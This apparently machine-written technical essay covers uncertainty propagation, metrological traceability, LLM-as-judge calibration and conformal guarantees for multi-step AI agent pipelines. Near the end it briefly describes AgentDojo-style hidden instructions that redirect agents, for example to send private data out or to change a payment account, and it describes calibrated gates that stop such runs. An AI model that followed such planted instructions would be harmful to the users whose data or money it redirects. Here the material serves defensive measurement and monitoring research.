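| Warning about a hard-to-read invoice | Whether the total is ready to publish | Informing the user | The report | The pipeline's | The firm's manager |
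| Share of invoices with doubtful digits | Whether the agent can handle such scans | Reviewing the agent | An audit file | The pipeline's | An auditor |

The signal changes meaning from step to step, which is fine if the pipeline tracks the change. Suppose the report instead shows "80% confidence" beside the 135 tonnes. The manager would probably think the total has an 80% chance of being right, although the number is only about one invoice. Xia and colleagues call this "object drift". They use "role mismatch" for cases where a score is used for a purpose it can't support. For example, the model's raw score might be good enough to rank invoices for checking, but not to decide which ones can go unchecked.

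The scheme also shows where information can be permanently lost. If the pipeline doesn't save the two possible readings, neither the manager nor the auditor can recover them from the total. But the scheme only describes signals and has no rule for calculating the uncertainty of the total. Xia and colleagues say it is an open problem to determine when a calibrated score stays calibrated after a step combines it with others.

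### What a later step can recover

Shi and colleagues measured how much of an agent's uncertainty is still detectable after a handoff. They gave Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, questions from HotpotQA without the supporting documents. The model had to write a web search query, read the snippets that came back and answer. They calculated the semantic entropy of 20 answers to each question and classed questions as highly uncertain if the answers varied widely. A second component then had to identify those questions from what the model passed on.

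| Passed on | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| Answer and an uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| Answer and a description of the uncertainty | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| Answer and the model's hidden state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The hidden state is the list of numbers that the model computes internally as it writes. It contains information about doubt, which Shi and colleagues call "latent uncertainty" and propose attaching to handoffs.

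The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because 79% of the questions in a 600-question breakdown counted as highly uncertain. If the comparison used the same mix, a component that always answered "uncertain" would also have been right 79% of the time, and only the hidden state clearly beats that. AUROC isn't inflated by this imbalance, and it shows that the answer alone carries little information about how uncertain the component was. The dataset's difficulty labels don't help either, since 78% of the easy questions and 77% of the hard ones were highly uncertain.

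The experiment doesn't show that the first component has to pass on a hidden state to convey its uncertainty. The second component turned the hidden state into a score to make its prediction. The first component could have computed that score itself and passed it on, with the same AUROC of 0.874. So the uncertainty score in the comparison was poor, but a better single number might have been enough for this task. A hidden state might be more useful for working out why an answer is uncertain and what to do about it, but the comparison didn't test this. Because the labels come from semantic entropy, they also miss any error that all 20 answers share.

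Some pipelines also can't pass hidden states between steps. A firm that rents a model usually gets only its text and perhaps some token probabilities. Even with full access, a model can't use the hidden states of another vendor's model unless someone trains a translation between the two, and an update to either model could break that translation. Spreadsheets and accountants can't use hidden states at all. Shi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and recommend adding a readable summary when people need to inspect the result. For most mixed pipelines, the realistic choice is therefore between numbers and text.

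### Numbers that carry their sources

Metrologists have software for passing on numerical uncertainty. *An extension to GUM methodology* (2013) describes the GUM Tree Calculator, which replaces ordinary numbers with "uncertain numbers", each containing an estimate and its uncertainty. When a program subtracts one uncertain number from another, the software also calculates the uncertainty of the difference.

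The Swiss metrology institute, METAS, has a similar library called UncLib. Zeier, Wollensack and colleagues (2025), in *VNA Tools*, explain how it works in software for measuring radio-frequency components. Each result is an object with three parts:

- its value
- a list of the inputs it depends on, each with a unique identifier
- its sensitivity to each of those inputs

When the program adds or multiplies two objects, it merges their lists, removes duplicates and updates the sensitivities using the rules of calculus. It can then calculate the covariance between any two results on demand.

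The identifiers matter because two results may share an error. Suppose one step calculates emissions for the firm's vans and another for its trucks, and each gets 67.5 tonnes from 25,000 litres of diesel. The emission factor's 2% uncertainty adds an uncertainty of 1.35 tonnes to each figure. If the steps pass on only the values and uncertainties, the next step may treat the errors as unrelated and calculate an uncertainty of √(1.35² + 1.35²), or 1.9 tonnes, for the whole fleet. The correct uncertainty is 2.7 tonnes, because both figures use the same factor and so share its error.

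With subtraction, ignoring the shared source makes the uncertainty too large. Suppose the firm's emissions fell from 150 tonnes to 135 and the same factor applies to both years. The factor's errors mostly cancel, so the uncertainty in the 15-tonne reduction is 2% of 15 tonnes, or 0.3 tonnes. Treating the errors as unrelated would give about 4 tonnes. The next step can't calculate the correct figure from each year's total uncertainty alone. It also needs a record of how much each result depends on the shared factor.

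Not all uncertainty software keeps track of this, as Giordano (2016) notes in *Uncertainty propagation with functionally correlated quantities*, which introduces a package that does. METAS embeds the complete objects in its digitally signed calibration certificates, so a customer can load them and continue the calculation without losing information. The files can reach hundreds of megabytes. The software can shrink them by replacing part of the list of inputs with uncertainties and covariances, but this loses some information.

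An agent pipeline can use such objects wherever it calculates with code. A reading from a scan isn't calculated from a formula, so it has to enter the calculation as a new input, with an uncertainty estimated from hand-checked invoices. Each source also needs a consistent identifier. If one step records "diesel factor, government table" and another "official diesel value", the software will treat them as two sources. Code should assign the identifier once, when the agent looks up the factor, so that models don't each write their own.

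Identifiers are useful even when nobody knows the correlation between two readings. If both list the same model version and the same supplier's layout, a later step can at least avoid treating their agreement as independent confirmation.

In 2014, Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley proposed a programming data type called Uncertain, which holds a probability distribution instead of a single value. When a program checks whether a walker's GPS speed is above 4 miles per hour, for example, it gets a probability, and the programmer decides how high the probability must be before the program acts. *PPDL: LLM-Based Flows as Probabilistic Programs* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models, with a programming language that carries uncertainty through a series of model and tool calls.

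### A central controller or simple flags

Steps could pass their uncertainty to a central controller instead of to one another. Papamarkou, Alquier and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue for a controller that keeps a probability distribution over whatever matters for the task, such as which reading of an invoice is right. The agents don't need to exchange distributions or reason with probabilities themselves. The controller treats each of their messages as evidence and updates its belief in each hypothesis:

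new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the message if the hypothesis is true)^α

The symbol ∝ means that the controller then scales the beliefs so that they add up to 100%. The exponent α reduces the weight of unreliable evidence.

Suppose the controller assigns a probability of 80% to 140 litres and 20% to 740 litres, and a second model also reads 140. In past tests, that model read 140 on 90% of similar scans that showed 140 and on 30% of those that showed 740. That reading is therefore three times as likely if 140 is right, so with α at 1 the odds in favour of 140 rise from 4:1 to 12:1, a probability of 92%. With α at 0.5, the probability rises only to 87%. If the second model is a copy of the first, the two probably make the same mistakes, so α should be close to zero.

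Choosing α is difficult. Papamarkou and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting it from the sum of an agent's past prediction losses. Two copies of a good model would then both get high weights, even though the second adds almost nothing. The sum also grows every time the controller uses an agent, so a good agent with a long record could get less weight than a poor one with a short record. Using the average loss would fix this, but both copies would still get high weights. Papamarkou and colleagues list shared errors among the open research problems, and the controller could at least use source identifiers to identify where such errors are likely.

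The controller also needs past cases with known outcomes to learn how much weight to give each agent's messages. The proposal includes examples but no experiments. Papamarkou and colleagues accept that simple prompting works well for short, low-stakes tasks, but they expect a controller to help more as tasks get longer and evidence overlaps.

A flag is much simpler. Pandey's evaluation framework flags any step except the last if its confidence is below a threshold and its output still goes to the next step. This works with models from any vendor, and a person can easily inspect it. But a flag doesn't show how much the doubt matters. A doubtful 10-litre invoice and a doubtful 12,000-litre one would get the same flag.

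Flags also miss confident mistakes, including one of Pandey's main examples. In that example, the system matched a client to a nearly identical record with high confidence, so a confidence threshold wouldn't have caught the error. A controller could do better if it had learned from past cases that confident matches are often wrong for clients with near-duplicate records.

For the fuel job, a controller might be worthwhile for reading invoices, since the firm has thousands of old ones to train it on. The firm has too few past yearly totals to train a controller for the whole job, but it can flag doubtful steps, as long as each flag comes with the possible values and their probabilities.

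### A record for each handoff

The table shows what two steps of the emissions agent could pass on. The figures are invented.

| Field | Smudged invoice | Diesel factor |
|---|---|---|
| Result | 140 litres | 2.7 kg per litre |
| Uncertainty | 80% for 140, 20% for 740 | Standard uncertainty of 0.054 kg per litre |
| What it covers | The litres on this invoice, not whether the invoice belongs in the total | The published value, not whether the fuel is diesel |
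| Basis | An accountant's check of 50 similar scans | The publisher's range of ±3.5% |
| Sources | Identifiers for the scan, model version and supplier's layout | Identifier for the table's edition and row |
| Suitable uses | Calculating the total and choosing invoices to check | Calculating the total |
| Next check | The delivery note | The supplier's own fuel data |

The row on suitable uses addresses a concern that metrologists share. At a 2024 workshop run by the metrology bodies CIPM and IMEKO, Blair Hall of New Zealand's measurement institute pointed out that digital systems need strict logical instructions. Developers therefore have to decide both what information to send and how the receiving system should use it.

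Code should copy these records from step to step and do the arithmetic. The language model can read them, for example to decide whether to look for the delivery note, but it shouldn't rewrite them. The 80% also needs a reference outside the agent, so the record names the accountant's check.

### What the user sees

The manager doesn't need all of this. For the total of 135 tonnes, the factor contributes a standard uncertainty of 2.7 tonnes. Small reading errors of 3% on each of 100 similar-sized invoices add 0.4 tonnes if they are unrelated. Together they give 2.73 tonnes, or an expanded uncertainty of about 5.5 tonnes with a coverage factor of 2. The agent could report:

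> Burning the fuel on last year's invoices for owned and leased vehicles released 135 tonnes of carbon dioxide, give or take 5.5 tonnes (coverage factor 2). Most of this uncertainty comes from the published diesel factor. Separately, one invoice is hard to read. There is a 20% chance that it shows 740 litres instead of 140, which would add 1.6 tonnes. The delivery note should settle this. The range does not allow for invoices missing from the folder.

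Code should fill in the numbers from the records, since a model that writes the whole report itself might drop the last sentence or turn the 20% chance into "a minor discrepancy". The report should also link to the full records, because the firm may later need the emission factor's identifier to compare the 5.5 tonnes with next year's total.

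## Tracing a stated uncertainty back to a reference

In the record for the smudged invoice, the 80% probability for 140 litres comes from an accountant's check of 50 similar scans. If the agent had made the number up, the next step would still receive 80%. Metrologists guard against this by linking every result and its uncertainty to a reference outside the instrument. A firm can do something similar for an agent, though the reference is weaker and the links to it break more easily.

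### What metrological traceability requires

The International Vocabulary of Metrology defines traceability as a property of a measurement result, not of an instrument or a laboratory. Each calibration in the documented, unbroken chain behind the result must contribute to its uncertainty. Hall (2025) notes in *Modelling Metrological Traceability* that uncertainty entered the definition only in 1993. For a time, NIST's policy went further, recognizing traceability only when "scientifically rigorous evidence is collected on a continuing basis". A balance calibrated last year but dropped yesterday would fail this test, even though it still has its certificate.

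Hall uses a balance to show what passes down the chain. Suppose its readings are all off by the same unknown amount. To find this offset, a technician puts a reference weight on the pan and subtracts the weight's certified value from the reading. The mass M of anything weighed later is then

M = x − (x₀ − m) − e₁ + e₂ − e₃

where x is the new reading, x₀ is the reading for the reference weight and m is its certified value. The last three terms are errors that nobody knows, so their best estimate is zero: e₁ is the error in the certified value, e₂ the random error in the calibration reading and e₃ the random error in the new one.

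If the certificate gives a standard uncertainty of 3 mg and each of the two readings has one of 4 mg, the result has an uncertainty of √(3² + 4² + 4²), or 6.4 mg. The 3 mg combines errors from calibrations further up the chain. Even with a very good balance, nobody could calculate the result's uncertainty without the certificate's figure.

### Why a log is not enough

The emissions agent's log records where the diesel factor of 2.7 came from, but not how far off it may be.

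White, Neumann and colleagues (2025), in *Provenance information in metrological traceability*, distinguish provenance from traceability and argue that good provenance supports traceability. In their example, a national laboratory measures the same object on two widely separated occasions, using both its primary standard and an independent control standard. A provenance record links the results to a chart of the primary standard's stability. The comparison with the control standard provides evidence that the primary standard still works, and the record lets others find that evidence.

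In AI, "traceability" often means only provenance. NIST's *Building Measurement Probes into Agentic AI Ecosystems*, the notice for an April 2026 webinar, ties it to reconstructing the reasoning, tools and evidence behind an agent's decision. But if the agent misread 140 litres as 740, even a perfect reconstruction would not correct the 600-litre error. The firm still needs the log to check which model version and prompt the agent used, because a calibration applies only to the version and prompt that the firm tested.

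### A chain for an agent

The nearest equivalent for an agent starts with a person, here an accountant, who labels some of the agent's litres figures as right or wrong. A second model, the judge, labels the same figures, and comparing the two sets of labels shows how often the judge makes mistakes. The judge can then score far more figures than the accountant has time for, and the firm uses those scores to set the agent's confidence.

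| Link | Connection to the link above | What it adds to the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | The accountant compares each figure with the invoice and delivery note | The accountant's mistakes |
| Automated judge | The judge scores figures that the accountant has labelled | The small number of labelled figures |
| Scored steps | The judge scores new figures, and the firm corrects for its known error rates | The limited number of scored figures |
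| Fitted confidence | The firm groups figures by stated confidence and finds each group's corrected success rate | Even fewer figures in each group |

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge passes 90% of 1,000 figures that the agent read from old invoices. On 200 figures that the accountant has marked right, it passes 95%. On 200 marked wrong, it rejects 80%, so it passes 20%. If θ is the agent's actual success rate, the judge's pass rate should be

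p = 0.95θ + 0.20(1 − θ) = 0.75θ + 0.20

The judge therefore behaves like a balance in Hall's fuller model, which has a gain as well as an offset. A one-gram increase in mass might raise the reading of such a balance by only 0.75 grams, and calibrating it takes at least two reference weights. For the judge, the wrong figures give the offset of 0.20, and the right ones then give the gain of 0.75.

Solving for θ gives

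θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1) = (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 93.3%

where q₁ is the share of right figures that the judge passes and q₀ the share of wrong ones that it rejects. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take this correction from a 1978 paper on medical screening tests and add the uncertainty of each input.

The standard uncertainty of a share p of n cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). Combining the three shares with the law of propagation gives this budget:

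| Input | Estimate | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on 1,000 new figures | 90% | 0.9 points | 1.33 | 1.3 points | 30% |
| Pass rate on 200 right figures | 95% | 1.5 points | −1.24 | 1.9 points | 69% |
| Rejection rate on 200 wrong figures | 80% | 2.8 points | 0.09 | 0.3 points | 1% |

The combined standard uncertainty is about 2.3 points. A firm that reported the judge's raw result would give 90% with an uncertainty of 0.9 points, which is too low and understates the uncertainty. Even scoring an unlimited number of figures would only reduce the combined uncertainty to 1.9 points. Having the accountant label another 200 correct figures would reduce it by about the same amount.

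Lee and colleagues tested the correction on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbot replies is better. They used a tenth of the votes to calibrate GPT-4.1-mini as a judge and estimated six models' win rates on the rest. Correction removed nearly all the bias. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

The last link in the chain needs the same correction. Suppose the judge passes 60 of 100 figures for which the agent stated low confidence. The corrected success rate is 53%, with a standard uncertainty of about 7 points. With these error rates, the judge's raw pass rate is too high when the true rate is below 80% and too low when it is above 80%, so fitting confidence to raw scores would make doubtful figures look safer and safe ones more doubtful. The correction also assumes that the judge is equally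 reliable in every group. If it makes more mistakes on bad scans, the firm has to measure its error rates on those separately.

### When a judge is worth calibrating

The accountant's 400 labels could have measured the agent's success rate directly. If 93.3% of the agent's figures are right, labelling 400 random ones gives a standard uncertainty of 1.2 points, about half the uncertainty of the judge's estimate. Because only one figure in 15 is wrong, the accountant would also have to read about 3,000 to find 200 wrong ones, and those 3,000 labels would give the firm the success rate to within half a point without a judge.

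Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) found in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this is common. They had eight models judge one another's answers to multiple-choice questions. For text questions, calibrating the judge took fewer human labels than checking answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings, even without counting the labels spent finding enough wrong answers, and it never did for questions with images. In Lee and colleagues' tests, none of seven judges beat direct checking on Chatbot Arena, but GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

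A judge model can be accurate most of the time and still be a poor measuring instrument. Claude Sonnet 5's verdicts on GPT-5.5's answers were 84% accurate, but GPT-5.5 was right about 81% of the time, so a judge that passed every answer would have been nearly as accurate while providing no information. Calibrating Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly.

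Direct checking can also use the agent's stated confidence, even if it is badly calibrated. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. Their estimate of the model's accuracy was typically off by 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size, and by 4.6 points when they took equal numbers from each. Equal numbers did worse because most answers fell into a few groups.

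A judge becomes more useful with repeated use, because later batches need no new labels as long as nothing changes. It works especially well for comparisons. Suppose it passes 90% of the first batch and 92% of a second batch of 1,000 figures. The corrected improvement is 2.7 points, with a standard uncertainty of 1.7 points. Treating the two corrected rates as unrelated would give an uncertainty of 3.3 points. The correct uncertainty is smaller because the judge's offset cancels, as a balance's offset does when one weight is subtracted from another.

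Averaging many batches does not reduce the uncertainty from the judge's calibration, however, because the same calibration error affects them all.

### What serves as a reference when experts disagree

So far, we have assumed that the accountant's labels are correct. Suppose instead that 3% of the figures the accountant marked right are actually wrong, and that the judge passes 20% of these, the same rate as for other wrong figures. Then the judge must pass 97.3% of the truly right figures, not 95%, and the corrected success rate falls from 93.3% to 90.5%. This shift is larger than the standard uncertainty, and labelling more figures with the same error rate would not remove it.

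Choi and colleagues treat people's labels as another link to calibrate. To estimate the accountant's error rates, the firm would need to settle some cases more carefully, for example by having several people examine them. Without such cases, the firm generally can't determine the true success rate from one label per figure, however many figures it has. Choi and colleagues' correction also assumes that the judge and the accountant make mistakes independently, which is doubtful if both tend to misread the same smudged figures.

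The delivery note can settle most disputes about litres, but some questions have no such document. For example, the experts in the study by In and colleagues seldom agreed on which step had made an agent's run fail. For such questions, the reference has to be a procedure, such as a written standard and a rule for resolving disagreements.

Some references in metrology also rest partly on agreement. For example, laboratories use an agreed value for the triple point of water, the temperature at which ice, liquid and vapour coexist. Hall distinguishes the error in the agreed value, which every laboratory shares, from the error in each laboratory's own equipment. Comparing laboratories can reveal the equipment errors but not the shared one. Likewise, a firm could give the same 100 outputs to two panels that follow the same rules. Differences between the panels' judgements would show how consistently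 people apply the rules, but not whether the rules are right.

Experts sometimes disagree because the question is a matter of taste, such as whether a summary is clear. Lee and colleagues suggest that the target may then have to be a distribution over people's judgements. For example, a firm could estimate the share of readers who would find the summary clear.

### How the chain breaks

A certified weight changes slowly, but a provider can replace the judge's model overnight. Suppose an update makes the judge stricter, so that it passes 91% of right figures instead of 95%. If the agent hasn't changed, the judge's overall pass rate falls to 86.3%, and applying the old correction gives a success rate of 88.4%. The firm would think the agent had become 5 points worse. A change to the judge's prompt can have the same effect.

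Updating the agent can also invalidate the calibration, even if the judge stays the same, because a judge's error rates depend on the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. A new model may misread fewer digits but more often fill blank fields with plausible invented figures, which are harder to catch.

Half of the figures in the accountant's set were right, compared with 93% in the agent's actual work. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid despite such a difference, as long as the judge passes right figures and wrong figures at the same rates in both. A common alternative is to subtract the judge's average error. The judge passes 57.5% of the accountant's set, 7.5 points too many, so this method would lower its 90% pass rate on the agent's work to 82.5%, more than 10 points below the true rate.

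But if a new supplier sends handwritten invoices and the judge finds them harder to read, neither method works. (Changes in the tasks also weaken conformal guarantees.)

A judge that shares the agent's mistakes is harder to notice. Suppose the firm made the 200 wrong figures by planting errors, and the judge rejects 80% of those but only 50% of the agent's natural mistakes. The correct calculation is then (0.90 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1), or 88.9%. The budget doesn't reveal this 4-point error, because the 1% of variance it attributes to the check on wrong figures covers only the chance effects of using 200 figures. It assumes that the judge rejects planted errors and natural mistakes at the same rate.

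### Recalibrating after a change

The work needed to recalibrate depends on which link has changed. If only the judge or its prompt has changed, the firm can rerun the judge on the accountant's 400 figures, since their labels still hold. A new agent model requires new outputs and new labels, because its mistakes may be different. A new supplier requires labels for that supplier's invoices, and a new rule about what counts as right requires relabelling the existing figures. In every case, the firm also has to recalculate whatever comes after the changed link, including the fitted confidences.

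The firm has to notice the change first. It can keep a fixed set of labelled figures and run the judge on them regularly, much as White and colleagues' laboratory uses its control standard. If the verdicts start to differ by more than they usually do between runs, the judge has changed. This check can't detect a change in the invoices, because the control figures stay the same. The accountant therefore also needs to label a random sample of figures from this year's invoices. If a developer uses the labelled figures to improve the judge's prompt, the firm needs a separate set to calibrate the judge, or the judge will look better than it is.

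Zeuner and Couvreur, in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification*, similarly recommend verifying AI used in metrology before it goes into service and periodically afterwards.

### What standards and metrology bodies are doing

NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI*, a project page from May 2026, addresses roughly the middle of this chain. It describes automated judges that check an agent's citations during or after its work. The test system answers a research question by writing a report with citations to a set of authoritative documents. For each citation, the probes check whether the source supports the claim, whether the report conveys the source's full message, and whether the source is strong enough for the claim. The verdicts and reasons go into an audit trail.

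The documents that people have selected serve as the reference, and the probes check citations against them. The project page gives no error rates for the probes, so a user can see why a citation passed but not how often such results are wrong. In the long run, NIST hopes to offer fully characterised measurements of how well evidence supports an agent's results. NIST also runs an online Metrology Center that lists AI metrics and test methods and accepts public submissions, but it doesn't endorse the entries.

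The international bodies are at an earlier stage. The workshop announced in BIPM's *AI in a metrology context* (2026) took place on 11 March and covered metrology for AI and AI for metrology. The agenda, BIPM's *AI in a metrological context* (2026), lists talks on certifying safety-related AI, metrics and data for testing, and the role of national metrology institutes in AI safety. None of the talks has agents or chains of models in its title.

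Think Digital Partners' *NPL to lead new centre for AI measurement* (2026) reports that Britain's NPL is to lead a new centre for AI measurement with government backing.

EURAMET, the association of European metrology institutes, has asked researchers to work on extending the GUM. Its 2025 call, *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence*, invites projects of up to three years, with an EU contribution of at most €2.6 million each. Applicants should develop a framework for the uncertainty of AI outputs, test it on at least three uses, such as radiotherapy or autonomous driving, and prepare the way for adding it to the GUM. EURAMET also planned a workshop for autumn 2026, *Building Trustworthy AI for European Science*, to inform its 2027 research call.

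*Strategic Research Agenda 2023–2033* (Heidenreich, Bär and colleagues, 2026), from the European metrology network for mathematics and statistics, proposes treating a machine-learning prediction as a measured value and working out what traceability and uncertainty would mean for it. The network plans to have methods by 2027 for passing the uncertainty of input data through a single trained model. Methods for automated pipelines that include such models are due between 2028 and 2033.

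## Setting error guarantees for the whole pipeline with conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses an agent's errors on past cases to produce a range, or a set of possible answers, that misses the truth in at most a chosen share of cases, such as 10%. This works even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated and its errors don't follow a bell curve.

### From nine invoices to a 90% range

The most common version, split conformal prediction, sets aside some cases with known answers for calibration. Suppose an accountant reads nine invoices and notes how many litres the agent's figure was off by on each. The errors, from smallest to largest, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 11, 15 and 30.

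With n calibration cases, a 90% range uses the error in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is position 9, so the range is the agent's figure plus or minus 30 litres. If the agent reads 140 litres on the next invoice, the range runs from 110 to 170.

This is because the next invoice's error is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking with the other nine, so it is the largest one time in ten and otherwise lies within the range. This argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping the new case with any of the calibration cases would not change their joint distribution. Nine invoices from one supplier and a tenth from another would usually violate it.

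An 80% range would use the eighth error, 15 litres. A 95% range would need position 9.5, which rounds up to the tenth error, but the firm has only nine, so only an infinitely wide range would have that guarantee. For a finite range, the firm needs at least 19 checked invoices at 95% and 99 at 99%.

The method also works for categories such as fuel type, where the error score could be one minus the probability that the agent gave to the true fuel. If the threshold comes out at 0.85, the set for a new invoice contains every fuel with a probability of at least 15%. If the agent reads a faint label and gives 80% to diesel and 20% to petrol, the set contains both fuels. When the label is clear and diesel gets 98%, the set contains only diesel.

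### What the 90% refers to

The 90% is an average over new invoices and over the calibration sets the firm could have drawn. A different nine invoices would have given a different threshold. There is a 13% chance (0.8⁹) that all nine errors fall among the smallest 80% of the errors the agent makes, in which case the range will cover less than 80% of later invoices. With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage would typically be within about one percentage point of 90%.

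The guarantee applies to the firm's invoices as a whole, not to each kind of invoice or to any single one. If a tenth of the invoices are poor scans, a 90% range could cover every clear invoice and miss every poor scan. The smudged invoice might well be one of the misses, since 740 is far outside 110 to 170.

### Limiting an expected loss

Conformal risk control extends the idea from missing the truth to any loss between 0 and 1. The loss must never fall as the firm relaxes its threshold λ. If α is the average loss the firm will allow, it chooses the laxest λ for which

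(1 + L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ)) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss on calibration case i. The extra 1 stands for the worst possible loss on the new case.

Suppose the agent gives each invoice a doubt score and accepts its own reading if the score is at most λ. The loss is 1 if it accepts a wrong figure and 0 otherwise. With 99 checked invoices and α at 5%, the firm can raise λ as long as the agent accepts no more than four wrong figures, because (1 + 4)/100 is 5%.

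*G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. It pools the n calibration cases with the new case, leaves out each one in turn, and sets a threshold from the rest. The rule for setting the threshold counts the missing case as a full loss, so the total loss of all n + 1 cases at that threshold is at most α(n + 1). Let λ* be the laxest threshold that keeps the total within this limit. None of the n + 1 thresholds is laxer than λ*, so the loss on each left-out case is no greater at its own threshold than at λ*. These losses therefore add up to at most α(n + 1), and their average is at most α. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its expected loss is also at most α.

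This limits the share of all invoices that are both accepted and wrong, but not the share of accepted invoices that are wrong. If the agent accepted only 20 of the 99 invoices and misread four of those, it would still satisfy the rule, even though a fifth of the accepted figures would be wrong.

### Three steps at 90%

Suppose the firm calibrates the search for invoices, the reading of the litres and the choice of emission factor separately, each at 90%. If misses are independent across steps, no step misses in 72.9% of runs (0.9³). If no two misses ever fall in the same run, the figure is 70%, which is the most the firm can guarantee without knowing how the steps depend on one another.

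The Bonferroni correction fixes this by dividing the error allowance among the steps. If the total is 10%, each of the three steps gets about 3.3%. At most 10% of runs then contain a miss, even if no two misses occur in the same run. The firm can give a harder step a larger share, as long as it doesn't use the calibration data to choose the shares. But a smaller allowance requires more calibration cases (at least 29 here, instead of nine), and the ranges are wider than necessary if misses tend to occur in the same runs.

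The alternative is to calibrate one score for the whole run. *PASC* (Kotte, 2026) uses the largest of the steps' scores, because every step's score is below a shared threshold exactly when the largest one is. The firm takes the largest score from each calibration run and applies the ordinary conformal procedure to those scores. The guarantee then covers all the steps together, however they depend on one another.

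A shared threshold requires comparable scores, though. If the litres score is an error in litres and the fuel score runs from 0 to 1, the litres score is nearly always the largest. A threshold of 30 would then put every possible fuel in the set. The firm could avoid this by converting each score to its percentile among a separate group of cases.

### High coverage without correct answers

Kotte tested PASC on a pipeline that finds names in news sentences, links each name to an entry in a knowledge base and assigns it a type. Kotte used 1,000 sentences for calibration and 500 for testing. The table shows how often all three steps were covered.

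| Target | Separate calibration | Bonferroni | PASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 90.8% | 96.5% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.4% | 96.4% |
| 80% | 65.7% | 88.7% | 76.6% |

PASC's 96.4% coverage at the 90% target, which Kotte presents as an advantage over Bonferroni, suggests that many scores were tied. With 1,000 calibration cases and few ties, PASC's average coverage should theoretically be between 90% and 90.1%. The third step's scores do cluster around two values, and PASC's threshold was the same in all five resamplings.

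PASC fell three points short of its 80% target. Kotte suggests that a single threshold suits stricter targets better, but a valid guarantee should hold at every target. A shortfall of this size on 500 sentences could be chance, but the first step also fell short when calibrated alone, covering 90.6% of the test sentences at a 95% target. When Kotte pooled the calibration and test sentences and divided them at random, coverage averaged 95.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The original two sets were therefore probably not exchangeable.

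A bigger problem is that none of the scores uses the true answer. The first step's score is one minus the probability of the predicted tag, taken for the least certain word. The second step uses the score of its top-ranked entry, and the third uses the probability of its most likely type. A sentence counts as covered if the pipeline's confidence in its own output was high enough, so a pipeline that mislabelled every name with high confidence would have 100% coverage. The guarantee is only about how often the pipeline will accept its output, whether or not that output is right.

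Kotte also applied the thresholds from the news sentences to tweets and Wikipedia text. PASC and Bonferroni had 100% coverage on both, while separate calibration had 65% on tweets and 59% on Wikipedia text. With these scores, 100% coverage means that the pipeline accepted everything it produced from unfamiliar text, so the result doesn't show that the methods are robust.

The theorem is sound, and it becomes a guarantee about correctness if the scores use true answers. For the third step, the score would be one minus the probability of the true type. In the fuel example, the scores would come from the accountant's figures, and any run where the search missed an invoice would get the worst possible score.

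### Calibrating the whole run

Steps within a run are not exchangeable, because they can be different tasks, such as searching a folder and multiplying two numbers, and each step depends on the ones before it. Complete runs can still be exchangeable with one another, so several methods calibrate on complete runs instead of individual steps.

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, give each step a risk score s between 0 and 1 and combine them into

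S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂) … (1 − sₙ)

The agent's result is accepted if S is at most λ. The loss is 1 if the result is accepted and any step failed. A method that checks only the final answer would miss many of these failures. Conformal risk control uses S only as a score, so the guarantee doesn't require the steps to be independent, even though the formula for S looks like a probability of independent failures.

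In the most realistic test of ToolChain-CRC, a simple program without a language model answered questions by finding passages of text and sometimes using a counting tool. After the tasks became harder, calibrating only the final answer left 35.5% of them both accepted and wrong, against a target of 8%. ToolChain-CRC met the target, with 5.5%, but mainly by stopping 86.4% of tasks. About 40% of the 13.6% it accepted were wrong.

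Yu and colleagues calibrate a threshold, λ, for stopping an agent before it does harm. A gate scores each proposed action and stops the run if the score is above λ. The loss is 1 if any listed kind of harm, such as sending private data outside the organisation, occurred before the stop. They replayed 984 recorded runs from each of two 14-billion-parameter Qwen models on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents against hidden instructions meant to redirect them.

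Their comparison with a limit on harmful *steps* shows why it matters whether the limit applies to steps or whole runs. With a 5% limit on harmful steps, 2.7% of one model's steps counted as harmful, but harm occurred in 13.3% of its runs, the same share as with no gate. One harmful action among many harmless ones hardly affects the step rate. Calibrating on whole runs at 5% cut the share of harmful runs to 3.5%. However, that gate stopped about half of the runs, and the share of tasks the agent finished without help fell from 44% to about 17%.

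G-CARB also selects which earlier records the gate receives by following links between them, such as when the agent reads a file and later emails it. On AgentDojo, a random selection of the same size did about as well. Following links helped only in runs constructed to test it.

### Calibrating parts of a run

An error limit for the whole run can still allow serious errors. Suppose the agent fills in 100 figures in litres and one year. A wrong year ruins the total, but the year is less than 1% of the fields, so a 1% limit on wrong fields would allow the agent to get the year wrong in every run.

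*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents' tool calls. A payment call, for instance, contains an account and an amount, and hidden text in an email might change the account. If fields with one role make up a share p of all fields, an overall limit of α allows a violation rate of up to α/p in that role. Fields that set where an action goes, such as accounts and recipients, made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% overall limit allowed about 8% of them to be wrong.

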